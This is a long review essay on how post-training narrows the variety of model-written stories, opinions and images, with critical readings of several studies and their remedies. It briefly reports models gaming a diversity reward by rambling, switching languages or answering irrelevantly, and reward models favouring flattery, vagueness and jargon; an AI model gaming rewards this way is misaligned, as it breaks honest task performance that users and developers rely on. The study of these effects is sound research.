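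In the RL-Zero results, reinforcement learning kept 93% of the stories' diversity without a KL penalty, but seems to have done so mainly because it changed the stories little. The automatic rewards were not designed for fiction, and the judge found the stories hardly better than the base model's. On a set of everyday instructions, the version trained on general requests did improve, beating the base model 77% of the time. Its semantic diversity on those instructions fell by about half, though the effective number of answers fell only from 2.2 to 2.0. In the Instruct models, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics, where the reward applied directly.

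Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers are alike because the models reason before answering. They made the models skip the reasoning, and on most tasks the answers stayed about as similar as before. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that users can't undo it by switching to direct answers. But their own figures show that diversity roughly doubled on the three summarising tasks, an exception they don't discuss. The summaries also became much worse, so the added variety may consist largely of bad summaries.

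### Human openings with machine endings

The 16 stories in that comparison could be similar in many ways, and the distance between embeddings doesn't show which. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for particular losses. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 written from prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its length and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model write the rest, five times each. They compared these endings with the author's own.

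To measure thematic movement, the researchers turned each sentence into an embedding and calculated the distance from one sentence to the next. The score is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their average. It is high if a story dwells on one thing and then jumps, and low if it advances in even steps. For emotion, they had a program give each sentence one label, then counted the sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, and the neutral ones. For style, they used embeddings designed to ignore content and measured how much the continuations of different stories varied.

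Li and colleagues gave the base model only the opening of the story, but gave the later checkpoints an instruction to continue the story, in chat format. Any difference between the base model and the SFT model could therefore come from the instruction rather than the training. To check this, they also gave the base model the instruction in plain text. The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*.

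| Who continued the story | Unevenness of thematic movement | Sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity | Neutral sentences | Variation in style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 0.101 | 41% | 29% | 1.00 |
| Base model, opening only | 0.093 | 79% | 13% | 3.02 |
| Base model, with instruction | 0.100 | 69% | 19% | 0.70 |
| After SFT | 0.086 | 37% | 35% | 0.52 |
| After DPO | 0.079 | 22% | 43% | 0.34 |
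| After reinforcement learning | 0.079 | 21% | 45% | 0.37 |

The instruction alone cut the variation in the base model's style from 3.02 to 0.70, a drop equal to over nine tenths of the apparent loss between the base model and SFT. Li and colleagues accept that this first step mixes the two causes. With the other two sources of stories, the instruction hardly mattered. It also can't explain the losses in thematic movement, because it brought the base model almost exactly to the human level. Karouzos and colleagues didn't run this kind of check, so some of the loss they attribute to SFT could also come from the change of format.

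The later steps don't have this problem, since all three trained checkpoints received the same instruction. Preference tuning reduced the variation in style by about a third and the share of emotionally charged sentences from 37% to 22%. Reinforcement learning changed little after that. This is better evidence that preference tuning narrows writing than anything in the other Olmo comparison, where it removed only 6–9% of the base model's diversity in the stories. The two results are compatible because Karouzos and colleagues measured whether answers to one request differ in meaning, while Li and colleagues measured tone and style. Training on people's preferences about how an answer sounds would be expected to narrow tone and style most.

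A fair description of the loss of emotion is that SFT corrected a base model that wrote too many angry and startled sentences, and preference tuning then carried the correction too far. The checkpoint after SFT was closest to the human level overall. Fear and sadness did not fall below the human level. Li and colleagues write that the final model is further from human writers than the base model was, in the opposite direction, but their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only barely. People expressed conflict in 20% of sentences, compared with 47% for the base model and 8% for the final model, so the final model is much closer to people on that measure.

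The final model's stories moved more evenly from sentence to sentence than the authors' did, even though its sentences were slightly further apart on average. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation, the unevenness score fell by 0.023 for the authors but by only 0.005 for the final model. Authors therefore seem to arrange the larger and smaller shifts in their stories, while sentence order contributes little to the rhythm of the model's.

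Emotion fell most in continuations of *New Yorker* stories, where the gap between the authors and the final model was 20 percentage points, compared with 6 or 7 for the other sources. The loss of thematic movement was about as large for StoryStar as for *The New Yorker*. The final model wrote in nearly the same way whatever it was continuing, so the smaller gaps arose because amateur stories were already closer to its style, not because it imitated amateurs better. On the researchers' measure of distance in style, the two most different human sources were 0.61 apart, while no two sets of the final model's continuations were more than 0.01 apart.

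The model departs most from stories in *The New Yorker*, which has excellent editors. Li and colleagues cite this in reply to the objection that a good editor also cuts excess emotion and smooths out a story. But they didn't ask any readers, so we don't know whether people notice or mind these differences. Finished versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 also wrote less charged and more even continuations than their base models, which suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to Olmo. The differences in style were less consistent.

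### Eleven words

Researchers can also search the published Olmo data for the lighthouses that recur in generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno sent each of five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times to an Olmo Think model and to three small commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They extracted characters' names, professions and settings, then searched for the smallest set of words that dominated the results. They arrived at 11, and 88.3% of the 20,000 stories contained at least one. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. The other words are Mara, Elara, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

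They then looked for the source of these words. The table gives their frequency per million words in 2,700 contemporary novels, in fiction from the web pages used to train Olmo's base model, in stories from Olmo's post-training data, and in the generated stories.

| Word | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
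| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The names and the lighthouse seem to have become common in different ways. Elara is almost absent from novels but 90 times as common in post-training stories as in web fiction, so the model could well have picked up the name from those stories. The lighthouse is barely more common in the post-training stories than in novels, but the generated stories mention it about 300 times as often, so something amplified it.

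Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words, or just under 4%. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% among the preferred answers in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Most of the SFT stories came from real conversations with ChatGPT, where users asked for fan fiction, jokes and a lot of adult material. The 11 words were much more common in some smaller collections. In a collection that teaches models to obey several constraints at once, 20% of the stories contained at least one of the words.

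The formula for preference tuning shows that a modest preference among labellers could raise the share of stories with one of these words from 4% to 88%. The odds have to rise by a factor of about 190. With β = 0.1, this requires labellers to choose a story with one of these words over a story without them about 63% of the time. With β = 0.01, 51% is enough. So a small and fairly harmless preference for gentle stories about old craftsmen could in principle put lighthouses in half of all stories.

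This calculation assumes that before preference tuning the model wrote such stories as often as they occur in the data, which may be wrong. A user who asks for a story about a famous cartoon character will not get Elias, so the relevant share is the one among stories that answer an open request, which Hamilton and Mimno don't report. If only 3,500 of the stories answered an open request and nearly all of the 3,053 were among them, a model that merely matched the frequencies in its data would reach 87%. The real case can't be that extreme, because the 11 words also turned up in fan fiction and toilet humour, but a milder version of the same effect would leave much less for amplification to explain.

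The rising share in the DPO data is also weaker evidence than it looks. DPO trains a model on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the comparisons don't generally train the model to add one. Counting the rejected stories would be simple. Sending "Write a story" to each published Olmo checkpoint to see when lighthouses start to appear would also be simple, and more informative than either count.

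Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the safest stories. Avoidance could contribute, but to reach 88% alone, it would have to eliminate more than 99% of the stories with none of the 11 words. If it eliminated 90% of them, stories with one of the words would still make up only 29% of the rest. Typicality bias doesn't easily explain the result either, because neither Elara nor a lighthouse is typical of the text that the base model learned from. The bias could still have acted later, if SFT had first made these words common in the model's stories.

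The other three models have no public training data to search. Hamilton and Mimno think it likely that all the companies used similar preference data, because the same words appear in all four models' stories. Another possibility is that the models learned from one another's writing. Olmo certainly could have, because its makers trained it on answers by models from several companies. Models could therefore have picked up Elias and his lighthouse from whichever model wrote about them first, even if no labeller preferred those stories.

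### When the default is hard to override

Narrow defaults would matter less if users could easily ask for something else. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training can also remove that option. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective but it could still adopt another when asked, from a loss of steerability, in which it also fails to do so.

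Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such differences, they trained one copy of a model to always choose the first side and another to always choose the second. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with SFT and DPO, Llama 3.1 with SFT and RLHF, and Gemma 4 with SFT. They kept some questions out of training, including every question about work and family.

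Default collapse came quickly with SFT. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, even if they had leaned the other way before. Steerability declined more gradually. At first the models could follow either side on request, but with more training they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever side the researchers asked for. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty made them worse. When the models answered in their own words, they could argue for the other side for longer before they began to lose that ability too.

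A model that ignores such a request might not recognize which answer fits it, or might recognize the answer and still not give it. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues asked the models only to identify the answer that expressed a given side. When models failed to follow a request, they usually also failed to identify the right answer. The researchers then briefly trained the fully collapsed Llama models on identification alone. The models' success at both identifying the right answer and giving it on request rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the default stayed mostly the same. Some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the two tasks, but the ability was evidently easy to restore.

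This experiment is deliberately extreme, because developers don't train a model to give one side of a question every time. It shows what one-sided data can do, but not how far assistants have gone in that direction. As a rough indication, both final models in the Olmo comparison kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity on a set of questions about contested topics, even less than they kept in fiction.

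In fiction, requests still work to some extent. When researchers told models to avoid the names they used most, the models mostly did so, but then overused others. The final Olmo model, however, hardly responded to the style of an opening from *The New Yorker*, which implicitly calls for an ending in the same manner. Users may find it easier to exclude a detail, such as a lighthouse, than to get a different kind of story.

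### Data, method and the removal of bad answers

Some of the lost variety is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes will become less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how large this effect is on six tasks where software can check the answers. They measured diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones to see how much of the decline remained.

| Task | Share of the decline that remains among correct answers |
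|---|---|
| Following precise formatting instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Simple programming problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems with worked descriptions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

Removing bad answers therefore explains between a sixth and nearly all of the loss. Nobody can check a story in this way. The base model's stories lost almost every comparison with the final models', so many were presumably poor, and some of their variety came from the different ways they failed. Researchers could estimate how much by having people discard the bad stories from every checkpoint and measuring the diversity of the rest. Until someone does, the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 effective stories is best read as an upper limit on the loss of good ones.

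Separating the effect of the data from that of the method is harder, because each stage of training introduces both a new method and new data. Narrowing after DPO could come from the way DPO amplifies small majorities or from blander examples in the preference data. Dierking and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They trained the same model towards the same answers with SFT and with DPO, and it collapsed both times, which suggests that sufficiently one-sided data will narrow a model under any of the usual methods. The case of text-davinci-002 suggests the same. In theory, though, preference tuning can narrow a model even when the data isn't one-sided, and no experiment here compared the methods on data with a realistic mixture of tastes.

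In the available measurements, stories lose most of their distinct content during SFT, before any preference tuning. If Karouzos and colleagues' measurements are representative, eliminating the loss from preference tuning would preserve only 10–15% of the variety in meaning that stories lose. It would preserve about half of the variation in style that Li and colleagues' model lost on *New Yorker* stories, measured from the base model with the instruction.

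## What happens when the data, the objective or the prompt is changed

Comparing a model before and after a stage of training mixes the effects of new data and a new method. An experimenter can separate them by changing only the examples, the reward or the wording of the request. If the outputs change, that factor must affect them. A successful remedy is weaker evidence of what originally caused a problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause, as glasses do for poor sight.

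### Training a model on one author's books

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon changed the examples in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, a writer received 20 samples of the author's writing, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

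The researchers also fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model for each of 30 living authors in the study. They bought each author's books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt. They then used ordinary SFT to train that author's model to produce each excerpt from its summary, leaving out the passages used in the test.

Readers saw a human passage and a machine passage without labels and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers served as trained readers but never judged their own work. The other 516 were general readers with college degrees.

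| Readers | Machine passages | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: chose the machine | Style: odds ratio | Style: chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Trained | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio here is the odds that a reader chose the machine's passage divided by the odds that the reader chose the human's. If readers choose the machine's passage 70% of the time, the two odds are 70/30 and 30/70, and the ratio is about 5.4. The ratios therefore make readers' preferences look stronger than they are. The paper describes the trained readers' first verdict as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing, but when judging quality,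 they chose the human passage about 73% of the time, less than three times as often as the machine's.

General readers barely agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for unanimity, was 0.08. Two of them judging the same pair would make the same choice about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. For trained readers, kappa was 0.41, or 77% agreement compared with 61% by chance. The general readers' preference is therefore a slight lean across thousands of choices, with little agreement about particular passages. Their tastes may have varied, as the researchers expected, or many of them may have had no strong view. The lean is probably real, and the paper cites a *New York Times* quiz with more than 86,000 readers, in which 54% preferred the machine's text.

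After fine-tuning, trained readers agreed much more about quality (kappa 0.67), although they chose the machine's prose only 58% of the time overall. They must have clearly favoured the machine in some pairs and the human in others. This makes the 58% less certain than it looks, because there were only 30 fine-tuned passages and trained readers judged each one nine times. The paper's confidence interval, equivalent to 52–63%, allows for repeated judgements by the same reader but not for readers agreeing about the same pair. Allowing for that agreement widens the margin of error to about nine percentage points either way, enough to include an even split. It is safer to say that trained readers stopped preferring human prose than that they came to prefer the machine's. The 74% result for style is secure.

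An AI detector called Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. To see how much clichés contributed to the trained readers' original dislike, the researchers had Claude list possible clichés in each passage and kept those that two of them agreed on. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high detector score and rejection by trained readers, and three stylistic features together accounted for 25.4%. Pangram scored most machine passages near 1 and most human ones near 0, so the score mostly reflects whether a machine or a human wrote the passage. Clichés therefore explain roughly a sixth of the trained readers' preference for human prose, and the three features together leave about three quarters of it unexplained.

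After fine-tuning, the share explained by clichés was 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. But by then nearly every passage had a low detector score, so there was little variation left to explain. Adding clichés to a good passage or removing them from a bad one would test their effect directly, but nobody did this.

The two sets of machine passages differed in more than their training data. Three models wrote the prompted passages, but only GPT-4o wrote the fine-tuned ones. GPT-4o also corrected grammar and awkward constructions in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them, which may have helped their ratings for quality. Still, in an author-by-author comparison of the two methods, fine-tuning improved the machine's results on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 24.

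Across authors, the amount of training text had almost no relation to the result. The Haruki Murakami model was trained on 22 books and the Tony Tulathimutte model on two. If two books can be enough to replace GPT-4o's stock style, that style is probably a default rather than a limit on what the model can write. This doesn't show which stage of training created the default.

The experiment tested style more than storytelling. The summary supplied the characters, the events and their order, so the model never had to invent a subplot or decide how a story should end. In *StoryScope*, choices like these still distinguished machine stories from human ones after stylistic editing. The experiment also didn't test variety, because each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage. All the judgements were blind, and the dismay of the writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed suggests that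 some readers would think less of the same prose if they knew its source.

### Matching the variety of a population

SFT on two teachers' answers severely narrowed the Olmo models' output, but SFT can restore variety if the examples are varied enough. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety with a collision ratio, a model's collision probability (the chance that two answers match) divided by that of people. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio of 0.5 means twice as many.

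They prove that SFT has no built-in direction. For models trained on different samples of the same data,

average ratio = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / people's collision probability

Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so two people give the same answer 50% of the time. If half the trained models learn a 70/30 split and the other half learn 30/70, the models are right on average, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time. Variance of this kind always pushes models towards being more repetitive than people, and so does the squared bias. The alignment term can be negative, and it can outweigh the other two. This happens when a model spreads its answers evenly over four options but people use only two. Two of the model's answers then match only 25% of the time, which makes it too varied.

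The researchers then fine-tuned four small open models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a kind of person and asked for that person's answer to a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model away from the human level. One Qwen model started close to it, rose to a ratio of 2.22 on an American survey, and recovered only with more data.

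On programming problems, the two Qwen models wrote programs that varied more in structure than people's accepted solutions, while the two Gemma models' programs varied less. The ratio of model variation to human variation ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models towards 1. Mode collapse is therefore not inevitable in language models, even after SFT. SFT pulls a model towards the distribution of its examples, which is narrow if they come from two other models and broad if they come from thousands of people.

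A ratio of 1 does not guarantee that a model answers as people do. If 70% of people say yes and the model says no 70% of the time, the ratio is exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from people's distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. That is a useful guarantee for a survey answer, but divergence adds up over the tokens of a long text. An average of 0.002 per token reaches 1 after 500 tokens, where the bound allows any gap.

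Their experiments did not include fiction. Applying the method to stories would require many people's responses to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues had difficulty gathering human answers, which suggests that such responses are now hard to collect.

### Asking for several answers at once

A user of a finished model can change only the prompt and the sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five stories about a bear, each with its probability, instead of one. The prompt also instructs the model to sample at random, either from the full distribution or only from answers with a probability below 10%. The user can keep all five, or software can choose one.

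They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to whatever it receives. When asked for a joke, it gives one particular joke. When asked for a list, it gives a typical list, and when asked for jokes with probabilities, it gives a typical distribution of jokes, which should be closer to the one the base model learned. They tested this with American states. When asked directly for one state, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude Sonnet 4 gave states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten attempts were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text.

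For example, three stories that begin "Without a goodbye", all from the ordinary request, open with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, a friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia in one story, the last star in the universe goes out in another, and a disc jockey collapses behind his turntables in a third.

In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of direct requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The table shows the average ratings.

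| Task | One answer at a time | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list gave almost all of the improvement. A model writes each item on a list after the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating them, which it cannot do across separate requests. For stories, the plain list hardly helped, and nearly all of the gain came when the model also gave each story a probability. It is less clear why the probabilities help, since nobody can check whether a story really has the 8% probability that a model gives it.

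Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on poems written by Tülu 3 at successive stages of its training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference tuning with DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's level. Some of the variety survives training, and a different prompt can recover it. This complicates the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that the narrowing is in the Olmo models' weights. They showed only that skipping the reasoning didn't help, and they didn't try asking for several answers at once.

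The standard version of the method lowered quality somewhat, more so in smaller models, and quality also falls if the user asks for too many answers at once. A user who wants one story has to generate five. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and in those larger models two more elaborate versions of the request also improved quality. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality, so it isn't clear that readers would agree.

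Zhang and colleagues developed the method from their theory of typicality bias, but its success is weak evidence for that theory. The same result would be expected if something else had narrowed the model's default answer and left its other knowledge intact. The method also doesn't change the style. The email about Patagonia leaves its reader "suspended in disbelief", and an experienced reader might still recognise it as machine-written.

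### Raising the reward of unusual answers

Developers can also change what preference tuning and reinforcement learning aim for. GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and adjust the rewards, in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. The developer first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a training batch, the software picks the one that is most probable under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

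new r(y) = r(z) + β log [π₀(z) / π₀(y)]

and answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. The less probable an answer was under the reference, the larger its bonus. Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimum turns π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) into π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every y, so all good answers become equally probable.

The changes can be tiny. In the earlier example, one of two correct proofs is 15 times as common as the other under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the rarer proof needs a bonus of 0.27 on a reward of 1 to become equally common, and with β = 0.001 it needs only 0.0027.

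GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method made language models' output more diverse without lowering quality, whether or not the task had a checkable answer. It also worked for a model that designs molecules. The method used no measure of diversity during training. The researchers got these results by changing the rewards, which supports their claim that the usual objective is a cause of the narrowing.

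Giving every good *text* equal probability may be the wrong goal for fiction. If a plot about a lighthouse can be told in ten times as many acceptable ways as a plot about a tannery, a model that met this goal would write about the lighthouse ten times as often. It would also favour length, because there are far more good long texts than good short ones. Quality above the threshold doesn't count, so a barely acceptable story would be as likely as the best one. The method is better suited to proofs or molecules, where any answer that passes the test is good enough.

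Another option is to reward variety directly, but models can exploit such a reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* lists switching languages, rambling and giving irrelevant answers among the ways they do so. Its method therefore rewards variety only when an answer passes a quality threshold, and it adjusts that threshold to each request.

### A reward model's taste in pictures

In image generation, the reward model may itself be biased towards a particular style. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures, gives high scores to smooth, glossy images even when people don't prefer them. In one example, the prompt specified minimalism and the picture came out oily and overworked, yet HPS-v2.1 gave it a high score and a human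 evaluator gave it a low one. Generators trained on such scores drift towards one look, which the paper calls preference mode collapse.

The researchers found that adding the word "realistic" to the request before scoring lowered the glossy picture's score. Choosing such words by hand is clumsy, so they had software learn a correction. A reward model of this kind turns the request and the picture into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. The researchers kept the image generator unchanged while the software learned which way to shift the request's numbers. They then trained the generator, FLUX.1-dev, on the corrected scores.

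To measure variety, the researchers wrote 3,200 requests that name particular kinds of face, artistic style, layout or lighting. The table compares the untuned generator with the researchers' own method and with two existing methods, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which used the uncorrected reward.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 score | Separate aesthetic score | Range of styles | Range of layouts | Range of tones | Similarity of faces |
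|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.310 | 6.42 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.280 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 5.89 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.391 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 6.07 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.348 |
| Corrected reward | 0.343 | 6.45 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.251 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest score from the reward model HPS-v2.1 but lost about three quarters of the generator's range of styles. A separate aesthetics scorer rated its pictures lower than the untuned generator's, so the gain was more specific to that reward model than general. Correcting the reward lowered the HPS-v2.1 score somewhat, but the pictures were at least as varied as the untuned generator's on every measure, and people in a user study preferred them most often. On GenEval, which tests how well pictures match requests, the untuned model scored 0.663, the corrected model 0.636 and Flow-GRPO 0.517.

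The corrected method also trains the generator differently from the other two, so the table alone can't show that the correction made the difference. But when the researchers ran their own method without the correction, it did worse on every measure. They also added a second reward to Flow-GRPO, for how well the picture matches the text, and changed nothing else. Flow-GRPO's range of styles tripled to 0.133, and its other three measures of variety improved as well. Both results suggest that the choice of reward is a cause of the collapse.

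The prompts in these tests explicitly request variety. A generator that returns nearly the same face for descriptions of different people has lost some of its ability to follow requests, the loss of steerability that Dierking and colleagues deliberately produced in text models. Users cannot easily fix this with a better prompt. The tests provide less evidence about how much pictures vary when the prompt leaves the choice open.

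### Keeping rare pictures in the training pool

Even a perfect reward can act only on the pictures that a generator produces during training, often a fresh pool in each round. If a kind of picture makes up 1% of the output, a pool of 24 contains at least one example 21% of the time. If its share falls to 0.1%, the chance drops to about 2%. When a pool has no example, training can't reinforce that kind of picture, and its share can fall further.

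*RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) broke this loop without changing the reward. For three quarters of the pictures in the pool, the generator from before reward training runs about the first tenth of the denoising steps, when the rough layout forms. The current generator then finishes the pictures. A simpler method, reusing a stock of finished pictures from the original generator, worked badly. As the current generator improved, the old pictures fell behind in reward, so the generator mostly learned to avoid them.

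The researchers applied this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three training methods and three rewards. In their best reported case, diversity rose by 71% and the reward rose slightly, from 0.822 to 0.837. With a reward based on people's preferences, the score stayed within about 0.3% of the original.

They also used the original generator for the first steps with ordinarily trained models, but only when making the final pictures. This increased variety but somewhat reduced the reward. At equal reward, the models trained with the mixed pool were up to 44% more diverse, so the change in training itself increased variety. Since the same rewards were used throughout, the reward model's preferences cannot fully explain why the pictures became less varied. The training process also contributes, through a feedback loop like the one Sinha and colleagues described for text. *DiverseGRPO*, by Liu,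 Huang and colleagues, likewise attributes the problem to both the generation process and a reward that scores one picture at a time.

### Video

There is less comparable evidence on video, and much of it concerns speed rather than preferences. Video generators are slow, so developers often use distillation, which trains a "student" to imitate a slower "teacher" in a few steps. Students can also lose variety. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) gives a diversity score of 0.50 for the video model Wan2.1 and 0.34 for a student that works in four steps. Adding a learned adjustment to the student's first step, while leaving the rest of the student unchanged, raised the score to 0.43. The clips then matched their descriptions about 2.3% less well, and some of the new variety may not fit the request, according to the paper.

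*Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) proposes another remedy. It shows clips from eight random starts for the same request, and they vary more in pose, layout and composition than clips from the usual kind of student. But when *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* measured the released model on 320 requests, the model was no more varied than the usual student on the main score (0.336 against 0.337) and only slightly more varied on another.

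Variety and quality need not conflict. *Parallel Decoding Distillation for Fast Image and Video Generation* (2026) describes a method whose smaller video student ranked first on both among the methods tested. But in the same paper, the image student with the best human preference scores had lost much of its variety.

Preference tuning of video has been studied less. *BlockAlign* (2026), which tunes a distilled video model on preferences, checks for mode collapse by comparing clips from several random starts. It also reports that the tuned model scored slightly lower than an existing distilled model on requests for particular styles (63.2 against 64.2), and attributes this to training for commercial photorealism. That would be a mild version of the drift towards one look in images, but the result is based on only 43 requests.

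The diversity scores for video come from software that measures how much clips differ. A set of clips could score well and still contain the stiff or badly timed movement that viewers complain about. These remedies therefore address sameness, but the scores don't show whether they also reduce viewers' unease.

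## Whether the gap lies between training objectives and human values

Some remedies that worked changed the examples, while others changed the reward or the prompt. So people who say that generated work reveals a gap between training objectives and human values could mean at least five things, and each suggests a different way to close the gap.

| Where the gap would be | What should close it |
|---|---|
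| Between reward models and the people they imitate | More accurate reward models |
| Between judging one work and judging many | Asking people about collections |
| Between the majority's taste and other tastes | Separate models for separate tastes, or better judges |
| Between a work and its origin | Nothing in training, though honest labels might help |
| Between what developers could do and what they pay for | Money and different examples |

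### Preferences and values

Developers collect preferences, which are not the same as values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a thin concept, because it only ranks one option above another. Values such as beauty, humour and health are thick concepts, which describe a thing as well as praising it. On their account, people work out preferences from values by judging each option by several standards, trading the standards off where they can, and then choosing. A labeller might find one story funnier and the other more original, decide that the humour matters more, and click on the first, but the data set records only the click.

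The reasons missing from preference labels matter when circumstances change. Suppose two labellers choose the same lighthouse story, one because it is soothing and the other because it is surprising. By the twentieth lighthouse story, the first may still choose lighthouses and the second probably won't, though their original clicks were identical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly point out that a research paper's novelty depends on what researchers already know, so it isn't a simple feature of the paper.

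Some comparisons may have no answer. In one of their examples, someone must choose between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Perhaps neither is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but it might not. A single numerical score can't represent this, so a reward model has to treat two stories that are good in incomparable ways as a near-tie or rank one above the other.

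A defender of preferences could reply that developers ask too narrow a question. People also have preferences between collections of stories, or between a letter from a friend and the same letter from a program. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object that a ranking omits the reasons and assumes that people can always trade one value for another. The reply seems mostly right about sameness, since someone who is tired of lighthouses can presumably say which of two collections they would rather read. It is less convincing about authenticity, where the reason for the preference matters most.

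They propose training each AI system on standards that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on. A ghostwriter and a customer-service assistant would then have different standards for prose.

### Scores that people don't share

The simplest explanation is that reward models have learned to reward the wrong features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a language model rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or more like a list, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, it compared four reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers.

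The reward models' choices differed from the vote 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Having more of a feature correlated with winning the comparison at an average of +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the reward models tended to give higher scores to features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

This may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. People liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two answers. Perhaps jargon often accompanied real expertise in the training data, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself.

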